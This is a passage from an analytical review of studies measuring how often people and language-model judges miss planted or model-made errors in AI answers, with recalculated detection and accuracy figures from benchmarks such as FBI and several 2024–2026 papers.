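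The fabrications also changed the style of the answers. The minor version of the sun answer added the word "surprisingly", and the major one added dramatic claims about revelations. Some participants may have objected to the sensational wording rather than to the false fact, and the experiment had no control edits to test for this.

About half of the participants saw a warning with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information. The warning raised the share of correct verdicts from 25% to 32% for minor fabrications and from 48% to 57% for major ones. Ratings of correct answers stayed at about 4, so the warning didn't just make people more suspicious of everything. It also can't have taught them any facts about the sun, which suggests they had some ability to spot errors that they weren't using. However, the improvement was small, and the warning didn't significantly reduce how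 often people liked or shared the fabrications.

### Time, search engines and pay

Hosking and colleagues told the people flagging errors in their studies to check facts using Google or Wikipedia. They paid them £0.60 for each pair of answers, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, or less than three minutes per pair. In that time people had to read the request (sometimes a whole news article), read two answers and check each for several faults, so they can't have looked up many facts.

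More time seems to help people evaluate sources. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), participants with enough time were better at judging the sources' relevance, trustworthiness and position. But among those with enough time, participants who could use a language model throughout scored 34% on judging trustworthiness, compared with 44% for those without one. The experiment did not test whether people notice planted errors.

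Giving people a search engine and paying them to find errors may not be enough to make them check. Stevens News, from Stevens Institute of Technology, describes a test in which learners used a chatbot that sometimes made mistakes. They had an online textbook, access to search engines, and a small bonus for reporting problems, but their average chance of reporting an error was only about 15%. Learners are especially likely to miss errors because they don't yet know the subject well enough to tell what to doubt. Some may also have noticed an error and not bothered to report it.

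In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task, and paying them for good performance had no consistent effect. They were more likely to accept wrong suggestions when they had to correct any error they flagged. A rating form that requires a written explanation for every reported error could have the same effect, since reporting an error takes more work than accepting the answer. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, so the choice of raters may matter more than performance pay.

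### Errors that need no outside knowledge

If people missed errors mainly because they lacked knowledge, they should catch most of them when given all the information they need. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tested something close to this at OpenAI (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). Paid labelers wrote summaries about one aspect of a long passage and gave some of them a deliberate flaw meant to be hard to detect. Other labelers then tried to list everything wrong with each summary, with no time limit and with access to the passage, which was roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words long.

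Participants found the intended flaw only 27% of the time (standard error 5 points). They were instructed to read only as much of the passage as they needed, so some may have skipped the part that exposed the flaw.

Labelers found the flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they also saw eight criticisms written by a model. The people who had written the flawed summaries judged 71% of the labelers' criticisms valid with this help and 73% without it, so the labelers weren't just accepting whatever the model suggested. Many of them could recognise a flaw once something directed them to it. The flaws were deliberately misleading, so labelers would probably find more than 27% of ordinary mistakes on their own.

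A more recent experiment, *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), made checking easier still by keeping the list of requirements on the screen beside the assistant's answer. It gave 180 people on Prolific three everyday decisions each, such as choosing an apartment or buying a smart lock. The assistant recommended a plan for each decision in about 200 words, and two of the three plans broke a stated requirement. One plan involved a two-week delivery when the user needed the lock installed within a week. When participants could ask for changes, they named the broken requirement in only about a third of the flawed plans. They complained about a nonexistent violation in about 1% of all plans.

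Zheng and colleagues used broken requirements as the errors, rather than false facts, because factual errors had proved even harder to find. In a pilot with 21 people, six found the broken requirement, but only one found a factual error that contradicted a source linked to the answer. The pilot is too small to give a reliable rate.

Half of the participants in the main experiment first answered two questions from the assistant about their preferences. They spent an average of 55 seconds reading the plan, compared with 81 for the other participants, and accepted 52% of the flawed plans unchanged, compared with 39%. They also felt the assistant understood them better. This looks like another case of a good overall impression making people less careful, although these participants may also have read faster because the topics were already familiar.

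Even professional knowledge doesn't guarantee that people will correct errors. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the doctors didn't adequately address the errors. The doctors were asked to edit the drafts, so these figures can't show whether they overlooked an error or thought it too minor to fix.

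Lack of knowledge can still explain some misses, especially in specialised work such as programming. But it can't be the main reason people overlook a delivery date that contradicts a deadline on the same screen. They more likely miss errors like that because they don't compare the answer with the available evidence.

### Noticing an error and keeping it

Zheng and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence on how often people notice an error and let it pass. At the end of the experiment, they explained each broken requirement to participants and asked whether they had noticed it.

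| What the participant reported | Number of flawed plans | How often they kept the flawed paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the problem | 162 | 24% |
| Suspected that something was wrong | 84 | 90% |
| Noticed nothing | 114 | 92% |

Participants kept the flawed paragraph in about 220 of the 360 plans. They reported noticing the specific problem in only about 39 of those, or 18%. The true share may be lower, because after hearing an error explained, people can easily believe they saw it at the time.

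Saunders and colleagues' results also suggest that noticing faults usually lowers the score. Labelers judging model-written summaries without help found a fault in 54% of them and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With the model's criticisms, they found a fault in 78%, and the average rating fell to 4.9.

Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study could ask for a change to one paragraph and keep the rest of the plan. Raters who have to choose between two whole answers may more often fail to penalize errors they notice.

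The people who only suspected a problem behaved almost exactly like those who noticed nothing. They accounted for about a third of the flawed paragraphs that participants kept. If a form records only the final choice, researchers can't see these suspicions or use them to decide which answers to check again.

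## How often model judges miss planted errors

Whether people miss more errors than a model judge depends on the judge and how researchers use it. In one test, GPT-4-Turbo missed from 11% to 76% of the same 483 factual errors, depending on its instructions and whether it had a correct answer for comparison.

Those figures come from Doddapaneni and colleagues' FBI benchmark, whose name comes from "finding blind spots" and "interpretable". It is one of the most detailed tests of model judges, but it tested judges from 2024.

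### The errors in FBI

FBI contains 2,400 altered answers. Of these, 516 are control edits, which shouldn't lower the score, and the other 1,884 contain a planted error. The errors fall into 22 categories, grouped by the ability each one tests.

| Ability | Errors | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 483 | Wrong number, swapped name, reversed fact, similar but false fact, added false fact, missing fact |
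| Reasoning | 494 | Wrong calculation, miscopied number, wrong final answer, wrong unit, wrong formula |
| Long-form writing | 528 | Grammar, spelling, inconsistency, wrong chronology, incoherence, vagueness |
| Following instructions | 379 | Doing too little, doing too much, ignoring the format, wrong sequence, unfounded assumption |

Most of the questions came from public test sets. One asks what a capacitor does in an electrical circuit, and another asks for a four-line poem containing the words peace, sky, race and ground.

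Seventeen graduate students checked the alterations, using a tool that highlighted the differences between the two versions. They accepted an error only if they thought it should lower the score. This vetting is good evidence that the errors are real, but it doesn't measure how many errors people would catch, because the students could see where each change was.

### Three ways of judging

Doddapaneni and colleagues had judges score a single answer, choose between the sound and flawed versions, or score the flawed version with the sound one as a reference. Some prompts asked only for a score, while others also asked for an explanation, included a rubric (a description of how to grade), or named the quality to assess. For factual questions, that quality was whether the answer contained made-up content.

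This table shows the share of errors that GPT-4-Turbo missed with five of the eleven methods.

| Method | Factual | Reasoning | Long-form writing | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 67% | 22% | 73% | 71% |
| Score with an explanation | 54% | 25% | 57% | 57% |
| Score with an explanation and a rubric | 73% | 33% | 85% | 80% |
| Choice between two answers, with a named quality and rules | 42% | 32% | 64% | 61% |
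| Score with a reference answer | 11% | 4% | 26% | 49% |

In Doddapaneni and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4-Turbo missed 904 of the 1,884 planted errors (48%) when it scored single answers with an explanation, and 397 (21%) when it had a reference answer. Their conclusion that even the best models and methods missed more than half of the errors on average slightly overstates GPT-4-Turbo's failure rate.

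The reference result isn't directly comparable with the others, because a judge with a reference only had to give the flawed answer less than full marks, not a lower score than the original. Of the 483 answers with factual errors, 108 scored 9 out of 10, which counted as catching the error.

The reference was also the text that GPT-4-Turbo had altered to make the flawed answer. Apart from the error, the two were nearly identical, so the judge could find the error by comparing them. In ordinary use, even good answers differ from the reference in many harmless ways.

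A miss is also a milder failure when the judge chooses between two answers. With the method in the table, GPT-4-Turbo chose the flawed answer in both orders for only 2 of the 483 factual errors. In 68 cases it accepted both answers as correct, and in 128 its verdict changed with their order. If each of these 196 cases counts as half a win, the sound answer would win about 79% of the time, even though the miss rate was 42%.

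Unfounded assumptions were an exception. GPT-4-Turbo consistently preferred the answer that misread the instruction in 65 of 81 pairs, and the sound answer in two. This may be because added assumptions can make an answer look more thorough.

### Which errors the judges missed

GPT-4-Turbo caught more reasoning errors than factual ones, probably because it could check the reasoning from the answer itself. But it often missed one kind of reasoning error that should have been easy to check, a wrong final result after correct working. When scoring with an explanation, it missed 44% of the 97 errors of this kind, compared with 23% of wrong calculations. It may have given credit for the correct working without checking that the conclusion followed from it.

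Missing facts were the hardest factual errors to detect. GPT-4-Turbo missed 64% of them when it scored with an explanation and 68 out of 69 when it used the rubric.

It also missed 80 of the 100 spelling errors when scoring with an explanation. GPT-4 penalized bad English heavily in Wu and Aji's experiment, but those answers imitated a language learner throughout, whereas FBI plants mistakes in otherwise polished text. The results may differ because judges tolerate occasional slips but not constant ones.

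When scoring with an explanation, Gemini 1.5 Pro missed 73% of factual errors and Claude 3 Opus missed 84%. Both missed more than GPT-4-Turbo, which may have had an advantage because it had written both the sound answers and the errors.

### A judge that misses more can discriminate better

GPT-4-Turbo's miss rate for factual errors rose from 54% to 73% when Doddapaneni and colleagues gave it a rubric, so the rubric appears to have made it a worse judge. But it also reacted to far fewer of the control edits. The measure d′, which takes false alarms into account, reverses the conclusion. Doddapaneni and colleagues don't calculate d′ themselves, but their results allow a rough estimate:

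- Without the rubric, GPT-4-Turbo reacted to 46% of factual errors and 29% of control edits. Its d′ is z(0.46) − z(0.29) = −0.10 + 0.55 = 0.45.
- With the rubric, it reacted to 27% of factual errors and 4% of control edits. Its d′ is z(0.27) − z(0.04) = −0.61 + 1.75 = 1.14.

With the rubric, GPT-4-Turbo was much better at telling factual errors from harmless changes, but it also changed scores less often. It may have changed fewer scores partly because the rubric prompt allowed only scores from 1 to 3. A judge might have detected a small error but not treated it as serious enough for a lower score.

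One problem with this estimate is that Doddapaneni and colleagues don't say whether raising the score of a harmless edit counts as a reaction. If it does, the true false-alarm rates are lower and both values of d′ are too low. The prompt with the rubric would probably still have the higher d′. For the two values to be equal, nearly two-thirds of the reactions to harmless edits without the rubric would have to be increases, and none of the reactions with it.

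The control edits also come from all kinds of questions, and there are no separate results for factual ones. Many are paraphrases of whole answers, which change far more words than a single wrong date does. This makes the exact values of d′ unreliable. Comparing the two prompts is safer, because GPT-4-Turbo judged the same errors and control edits with both.

The same calculation is useful for judges with a reference answer. Here, a false alarm means giving a harmless edit less than full marks.

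| Judge with a reference answer | Factual errors caught | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89% | 37% | 1.56 |
| Llama 3 70B | 99% | 87% | 1.20 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 93% | 67% | 1.04 |
| Prometheus 2 | 38% | 62% | −0.61 |

Llama 3 70B missed only 1% of the factual errors, but it gave almost nothing full marks. GPT-4-Turbo missed more errors but was better at telling them from harmless edits. Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically as a judge, has a negative d′, which would mean that it scored flawed answers above harmless edits. More likely, the d′ is negative because the control edits came partly from questions on which Prometheus 2 seldom gave full marks.

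### Naming an error without lowering the score

In some of the misses in FBI, the judge's explanation mentioned a mistake that its score did not reflect. Doddapaneni and colleagues took the cases where GPT-4-Turbo gave the flawed and sound answers the same score, and used GPT-3.5-Turbo to check whether GPT-4-Turbo's explanation mentioned a mistake.

When GPT-4-Turbo scored factual answers with an explanation, its comments mentioned a mistake in only 21 of the 260 cases (8%) where it failed to penalize the error. For reasoning errors, the figure was 47 of 124 (38%), so it apparently noticed a substantial minority of these errors but did not penalize them.

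The results changed when the prompt told GPT-4-Turbo to look for made-up content.

| Factual errors (483 in total) | General prompt | Prompt about made-up content |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered the score | 220 | 127 |
| Mentioned a mistake but kept the score | 21 | 111 |
| Total | 241 | 238 |

GPT-4-Turbo reacted to about half of the errors with either prompt, but the more specific prompt made it much less likely to lower the score. Someone looking only at the scores would conclude that it noticed far fewer errors with that prompt. This suggests that prompts can change how heavily a judge weighs an error without changing how many errors it finds.

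The evidence isn't conclusive. GPT-3.5-Turbo only had to check whether the explanation mentioned any mistake, so some of the 111 may have been complaints about something other than the planted error. GPT-4-Turbo may also have lowered some scores for unrelated reasons.

Developers could catch some of these errors by having a program read the judge's explanations as well as its scores. But with the general prompt, this would have reduced the miss rate for factual errors only from 54% to 50%.

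### Small errors planted by people

In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) had a human annotator plant the errors, whereas FBI used a model. They started with 106 answers to Korean questions, all scored above 4 out of 5 by human raters. They removed 18 unsuitable ones, such as made-up stories, and the annotator put false information in the rest.

Three reviewers then judged whether each altered passage was true. Son and colleagues discarded 34 answers because the reviewers couldn't identify the error, which left 54 that all three recognised as false. Discarding them made the set reliable but also removed the errors that people found hardest to identify. The reviewers were checking specific passages, so their success doesn't show how many errors they would have found in the whole answers.

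GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then evaluated the altered answers one at a time. Son and colleagues didn't know how many points a judge should deduct for each error, so they measured how often the judge's written feedback identified the error rather than how much the score dropped.

| Size of the altered passage | Errors | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 34 | 1 | 0 |
| Sentence | 13 | 4 | 3 |
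| Paragraph | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 54 | 9 | 9 |

Both judges missed 45 of the 54 errors, or 83%, and between them they identified only one of the errors that changed individual words. Many of the questions were about Korean culture, which the models may have known less about than the general subjects in FBI. The larger errors changed the argument of the answer, so the judges may have noticed that something didn't fit even without knowing the facts.

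The judges found many more errors when they saw the original answer alongside the altered one. GPT-4o identified 26 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 32. But both also invented reasons for preferring one answer, GPT-4o 13 times and Claude 16 times. Son and colleagues point out that two nearly identical answers rarely appear together in ordinary use.

GPT-4o chose the sound answer in 67% of the pairs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 69%. Son and colleagues also tested two reward models, which RLHF uses to predict human choices. They chose the sound answer in 43% and 39% of the pairs, which is consistent with guessing for a sample of 54 pairs.

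The same two reward models agreed with human raters on 89% and 90% of ordinary pairs of Korean answers, slightly more often than GPT-4o did. In each of these pairs, people had scored one answer above 3 and the other at 2 or below. High agreement with people on ordinary answers therefore doesn't guarantee that a reward model will penalize a false statement. Training a language model with these reward models would have done little to discourage the kind of errors that Son and colleagues planted.

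### Newer judges checking outdated citations

More recent tests still find large differences between judges. The *Judge Reliability Harness*, a testing program from the research organisation RAND, edits answers, sometimes preserving their meaning and sometimes changing it. In early experiments, none of four judges was reliable on every task, and even formatting changes could cause mistakes. *Seeing Isn't Believing* uses planted errors to test judges that evaluate both images and text. In some cases these judges missed more than half of the errors, although they did better when comparing two answers.

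Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested much newer judges than those in FBI and used a carefully designed set of sound answers. They studied one error, citing a technical standard that a newer one has replaced. The Internet Engineering Task Force publishes its standards and related documents as numbered RFCs, and an official index records which RFCs replace others.

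Shah and colleagues selected 48 replacements. For each one, the question was which document covered a subject on a particular date. The flawed answer cited an RFC that was already out of date by then. They compared it with three kinds of sound answer:

- the replacement, cited for the same date
- the old RFC, cited for a date before its replacement existed
- a different old RFC, which a newer document had updated but not replaced

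The second is a particularly good control because its answer is identical to the flawed one and only the date in the question differs. A judge that treats old documents as unreliable will therefore wrongly reject the correct answer.

The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents. Shah and colleagues removed any sentence in the abstracts that mentioned the replacement, so the judges had to infer it. The researchers counted an error as caught only if the judge gave as its reason that another document had replaced the one cited.

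| Judge | Outdated citations caught, out of 48 | Updated but valid documents wrongly rejected, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 | 6 |

The judges marked either of the other two kinds of sound answer as out of date at most three times in 48. But they seemed to rely on how similar two documents looked. They rejected an updated document only when its title was nearly identical to the newer one's, and they caught fewer replacements when the title had changed. Gemma, the smallest judge, caught 29 of 33 replacements with nearly the same title but only 2 of the other 15.

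An earlier version of the experiment shows why the date control is useful. Qwen 2.5 32B, a publicly downloadable model, caught 42 of the 48 outdated citations, which would put it ahead of Claude in the table. But it also rejected 43 of the 48 answers that cited the same documents for a date when they were still valid, so it was objecting to old documents regardless of the date. When the prompt included two worked examples, one of which showed a correct answer being accepted, the false alarms fell to 5 and the model caught no fewer outdated citations.

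The reasons that judges give also affect the false-alarm rate. Gemini complained about 22 of the 48 answers that cited the current document, but never said that the document was out of date. Shah and colleagues suspect that their wording of the question caused these complaints, because it used the old document's title. If they had counted every complaint, Gemini's false-alarm rate on these answers would have been 46% instead of zero.

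### When the judge has an incomplete record

Shah and colleagues then gave the judges a line from a record of replacements along with the two documents. When the record was correct, the judges caught nearly every outdated citation, and every judge except Claude stopped raising false alarms on updated documents. A simple program that looked up the answer in the record would have done just as well.

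Shah and colleagues also tested a record that omitted half of the replacements and wrongly listed the old document as in force in those 24 cases. The judges caught far fewer errors, even though they had the same documents as before. The researchers then tried presenting the record as an unverified note, or adding a warning that it was incomplete.

| Judge | Documents only | With the faulty record | Record presented as an unverified note | Record with a warning |
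|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

One extra line took Gemini from catching almost every error to catching almost none. No judge caught an error with the faulty record that it had missed without it. Shah and colleagues repeated the test with a different random half of the replacements missing, and every judge again caught fewer errors with the record than without it. The two halves overlapped, so the result is based on 36 different replacements.

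False information in the record can't fully explain the drop. In another condition, the line said only that no replacement was recorded, which was true. Gemini then caught 6 of the 24 errors and GPT-5.5 caught 10, still far fewer than without the record.

The judges may have been right to rely on the record, since nothing in the prompt suggested that it was incomplete. Warning them that it might be incomplete restored most of the lost catches for every judge except Gemma, but also brought back the false alarms. With the warning, GPT-5.5 rejected 8 of the 48 updated documents, the same number as with no record. It seems to have gone back to relying on the documents instead of weighing them against the record.

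For most of the errors they missed, the judges reported no problem at all. To test whether they had detected the conflict, Shah and colleagues added an option for reporting that the record and the documents disagreed. Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 errors but never identified the replacement as the reason. None of the other judges used it more than three times. This suggests, though only tentatively, that Gemini had often detected a problem that the original form gave it no way to report, and that the other judges had not. The option was an unplanned addition and was tested with only one wording.

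The experiment covered one kind of error in one collection of documents and had no human raters. Replacement RFCs often repeat the old title and much of the old abstract, which probably made the errors easier to catch from the documents alone. Contracts and regulations may not have such obvious clues.

### Access to the source and choice of judge

Shah and colleagues changed what the judge saw for one kind of error. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), who work at the company Hosho, did so for several tasks, including summaries, answers to questions, and claims about documents. Most of the errors they used weren't planted, but ones that people had found and marked in text produced by models. The study is still relevant here because it compares the same judge with and without the source material.

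In one case, an assistant had to use three passages to answer a question about the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. It replied that the passages didn't give enough information to determine the cost. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts, because the error could be detected only by checking the reply against the passages. When the judge could also see the passages, it found that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

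Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which differ in price by a factor of 10 to 17, on a collection of claims about documents. They measured each judge's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of flawed claims it flags and the share of sound claims it accepts, so guessing scores 0.5.

| | Range across the three judges |
|---|---|
| Without the source | 0.565–0.587 |
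| With the source | 0.775–0.795 |

The worst judge with the source did far better than the best judge without it, and the judges differed little in either condition. For this task, giving a cheap judge the source helped much more than paying for a better judge.

By the same measure, GPT-4-Turbo in FBI scored about 0.59 on factual errors when it explained its rating, and 0.76 when it was given a reference answer. These results are close to those of the newer judges, but judges may still have improved since 2024. FBI's questions were mostly about general knowledge, which a more capable judge is more likely to have, whereas a claim about what a particular document says is often impossible for any judge to check without the document.

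Kumar and colleagues wrote down detailed predictions before running their experiments. They report that only 32 of the 81 they tested met the standard they had set. Most of the numerical predictions derived from their theory failed. The large benefit of seeing the source is one of their simplest results and doesn't depend on that theory.

They also found that a correct reference answer isn't always a good substitute for the source. A judge of news summaries did no better with a reference summary than with no source (0.552 against 0.565). Giving the judge the article improved its precision, the share of its complaints that identify a real error, but adding the reference summary removed 82% of that improvement. Two good summaries of an article can include different facts, so a judge that treats one as the standard may object to accurate statements in the other.

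A reference answer helped on questions with a single correct answer. FBI's low miss rates with a reference answer are therefore a reasonable guide to how well a judge can check a calculation or a date against a known answer, but they are probably too optimistic for tasks where good answers can differ.

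## Whether the gap appears with errors that models made themselves

When models make errors themselves, there is no list of those errors to start from, so someone has to establish the truth afterwards, and that person's mistakes and biases affect the result. Checking is also expensive. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) puts the cost of having people verify claims from scratch at about $7.50 per claim. Many researchers therefore check only the cases where people and models disagree.

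### GPT-4 and crowd workers on 100 answers

In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to count factual errors in answers. To check whether its counts were meaningful, they had GPT-4 and crowd workers on Prolific count errors in the same answers, which Falcon-40B-instruct wrote to 100 questions from a Reddit forum about science, history and everyday life. They chose Falcon because GPT-4 found errors in about half of its answers.

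Two raters can divide the same mistake into different numbers of errors, so Mitchell and colleagues compared only whether each rater had found any error. GPT-4 and the crowd workers agreed on 61% of the answers. Mitchell and colleagues examined 30 of the disagreements and judged that GPT-4 was right in 77% of them, with a standard error of 7.8 percentage points.

These figures are enough to estimate how much more accurate GPT-4 was, even without checking the agreements. When two raters give the same yes-or-no verdict, they are either both right or both wrong, so the agreements add equally to both scores. Only the disagreements can separate them:

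difference in accuracy = P(disagree) × (P(GPT-4 right) − P(crowd right)) = 0.39 × (0.77 − 0.23) ≈ 0.21.

The two probabilities in brackets apply only to the disagreements, so GPT-4 was about 21 percentage points more accurate overall. The standard error is 0.39 × 2 × 7.8, or about 6 points. The 2 is needed because each disagreement that switches sides raises one accuracy and lowers the other. Allowing for the uncertainty in the 39% increases the standard error to nearly 7 points. The true difference could plausibly be between 8 and 34 points.

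The calculation can't show how accurate either rater was. If all 61 agreements were correct, GPT-4 was right about 91% of the time and the crowd about 70%. If only 45 were correct, the figures fall to 75% and 54%. Mitchell and colleagues also don't report how many of the crowd's mistakes were missed errors and how many were false alarms, so d′ can't be calculated.

The result also depends on Mitchell and colleagues' own verdicts. They had used GPT-4 as an evaluator throughout their paper, so they had some interest in its being reliable, and they don't mention hiding which verdict was GPT-4's. Random mistakes would make the gap look smaller than it was, but a bias towards GPT-4 would make it look larger. The gap would disappear if they were wrong about eight of the 23 disagreements they settled in GPT-4's favour. That seems like a lot of mistakes for careful checkers, though it isn't impossible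 if they read GPT-4's explanations first.

### Checkers that can search

GPT-4 worked from the question and answer alone in this test. SAFE, another automatic checker, uses Google Search to classify the claims in a long answer as supported or not supported. An audit of its disagreements with people could use the same calculation, but the result would measure the model and the search engine together. If the people worked from memory or had too little time to search, finding that SAFE was right more often wouldn't show that its language model was the better judge.

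*Verify with Caution* (2025) cites earlier work that found unequal access to information is a major source of error in comparisons of automatic evaluators with people. The choice of sources can also affect the verdicts. *FactAlign* (2024) describes replacing SAFE's Google searches with Wikipedia searches. The counts of supported claims closely tracked SAFE's (a correlation of 0.93), but the counts of unsupported claims tracked them less closely (0.82).

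An automatic checker can also be reliable when it accepts a claim but unreliable when it rejects one. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two annotators labelled 300 claims without seeing the verdicts of a checker called VeriScore. On the claims where the annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones.

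### Whether a cited passage supports a sentence

Giving people and models the same source removes the problem of unequal access. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) did this at TREC, a long-running evaluation of search systems. Research groups submitted 45 systems that answer questions and cite passages from the web. For each sentence in an answer, a human judge and GPT-4o decided whether the first cited passage gave full, partial or no support. The human judges came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had trained them for the task.

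On 22 topics, the human judges graded sentences without seeing GPT-4o's labels. GPT-4o and the human judges gave the same grade to 56% of the 6,742 sentences. GPT-4o was more lenient, giving the higher grade to 31% and the lower grade to 13%. It labelled 1,211 sentences as having no support, compared with 2,338 for the human judges. If the human judges were right, GPT-4o missed many unsupported claims.

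But when another person re-examined a sample of the disagreements, they agreed with GPT-4o in 51% of the cases from these topics, with the NIST judge in 31%, and with neither in the rest. The same calculation then gives GPT-4o an advantage of 0.44 × (0.51 − 0.31), or about 9 points. That figure depends on the reliability of a single judge, whom *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), a shorter account of the study, calls an expert. The judge assessed each sentence from scratch, so there is no obvious reason to expect a bias towards GPT-4o.

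The examples suggest that the NIST judges sometimes read too quickly. A human judge marked the sentence that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated as unsupported, even though the cited passage gave both ages. Another time, the judge accepted a claim about Swift and Harry Styles that wasn't in the passage. Thakur and colleagues suspect that judges sometimes relied on what they already knew. GPT-4o also made mistakes, such as ignoring information at the end of a sentence or marking a sentence as partially supported because the passage was on a similar theme.

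A second model would have been a poor choice for settling these disagreements, because models may judge similarly. Llama 3.1 405B agreed with GPT-4o on the disputed sentences much more than the independent person did (κ = 0.60 against 0.29), and both models used "partial support" for about half of the sentences.

On another 14 topics, the human judges saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. The topics were different, so the label may not account for the whole increase. Still, the result is a reason for caution about any study in which people settle disagreements after seeing a model's verdict.

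### Relabelling existing datasets

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, dealt with this problem by hiding the labels. They used four existing datasets in which people had labelled whether one text was consistent with another. They had four models, including GPT-4 and PaLM 2, relabel 160 examples from each dataset, and averaged the models' predictions. Two of the researchers then judged the cases where the models disagreed with the original label. They saw neither label, worked separately at first, and then discussed their differences.

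They concluded that 6% to 21% of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset, and that models perform better than researchers had thought. This doesn't mean the models were more accurate than the original annotators. The next table applies the disagreement calculation to their figures.

| Dataset's task | Disagreements, out of 160 | Settled in the models' favour | Models' accuracy minus that of the original labels |
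|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 63 | 27 | −6 points |
| Dialogue | 55 | 34 | +8 points |
| Fact verification | 28 | 13 | −1 point |
| Paraphrases | 36 | 10 | −10 points |
| All four | 182 | 84 | −2 points |

Overall, the models and the original labels were about equally accurate. Correcting the labels raises the models' scores because every disagreement with the original labels had counted as a model error. The models were much more reliable when confident. When they gave their own label a probability above 95%, the original label was wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

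Nahum and colleagues also had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk label 400 of the examples. These workers agreed with each other barely more than chance (κ = 0.07), whereas GPT-4 agreed with itself across four prompts with a κ of 0.71. GPT-4's agreement with itself doesn't show that its labels were accurate, since a model can repeat the same mistake four times. But the models also agreed with the experts much more than the crowd workers did.

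The method favours the models over the crowd workers in this comparison because Nahum and colleagues accepted the original label as correct, without checking, whenever the models agreed with it. A crowd worker who noticed a mistake in such a label would therefore have been marked wrong. The disagreement calculation avoids this problem only when it compares the two raters whose disagreements the researchers checked.

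Some disagreements have no right answer. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), models flagged suspicious labels in fact-checking datasets, and five of the paper's authors reviewed them, classifying 117 examples as mislabelled and 159 as ambiguous. If a large share of disagreements are ambiguous, whoever settles them is partly recording a preference for strict or lenient judging.

### Referees who see the models' reasons

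In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of news summaries. Two of the researchers settled disagreements between the models and the original labels, but they could see the original label, both models' explanations and the words each model had marked as wrong. When both models disagreed with the original label, the two researchers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases from one set and 55 of 63 from the other.

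Those rates are much higher than the 46% in Nahum and colleagues' blind review. The difference can't all be attributed to bias, because newer models may be better and an explanation can help a person find a real error. But Atasoy and colleagues' method for breaking ties clearly favours the models. If the two referees disagreed, the majority of five labels decided the verdict: the original, one from each model and one from each referee. When both models had given the same label, it needed only one more vote. One of the two referees was bound to supply that vote, so the models' label won every such tie.

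Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, compared GPT-5 with people on chatbot answers to medical questions. The first annotators were medical professionals, students training for medical professions, and AI researchers. They and GPT-5 looked for errors in each section of an answer. Medical experts and fact-checkers, hired through Prolific, then reviewed 834 sections, nearly all of which involved a disagreement among the annotators or between the annotators and GPT-5. These are the results when the medical experts' verdicts count as the truth:

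| | First annotators (average) | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors missed, out of 703 | 586 | 173 |
| False alarms, out of 131 sound sections | 22 | 62 |

GPT-5 missed far fewer errors than the annotators but raised nearly three times as many false alarms. The annotators and GPT-5 gave the same verdicts outside the 834 sections, so the disagreement calculation works here too. GPT-5 was about 17 percentage points more accurate across all 2,161 sections that contained claims. Using the fact-checkers' verdicts gives almost the same figure.

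The miss rates in the table aren't typical, because Cecil and Freedman selected sections where somebody suspected an error. The review may also have favoured GPT-5. The experts first judged each section themselves, but then read comments from whoever had reported an error and could revise their verdicts. Annotators who thought the section was fine left no comment, so the experts read only arguments for an error. Two experts reviewing the same section both found an error 79% of the time, but their agreement was hardly better than chance (α = 0.05) because they so rarely cleared a section.

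### When human labels count as the truth

Other studies treat the human label as correct instead of using a referee to settle disagreements, so the model judge cannot outscore the human raters. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) reports that, measured against human labels, a model judge missed 12 hallucinations in the work of AI agents and raised 36 false alarms. Any real error that only the judge noticed would be counted among those 36.

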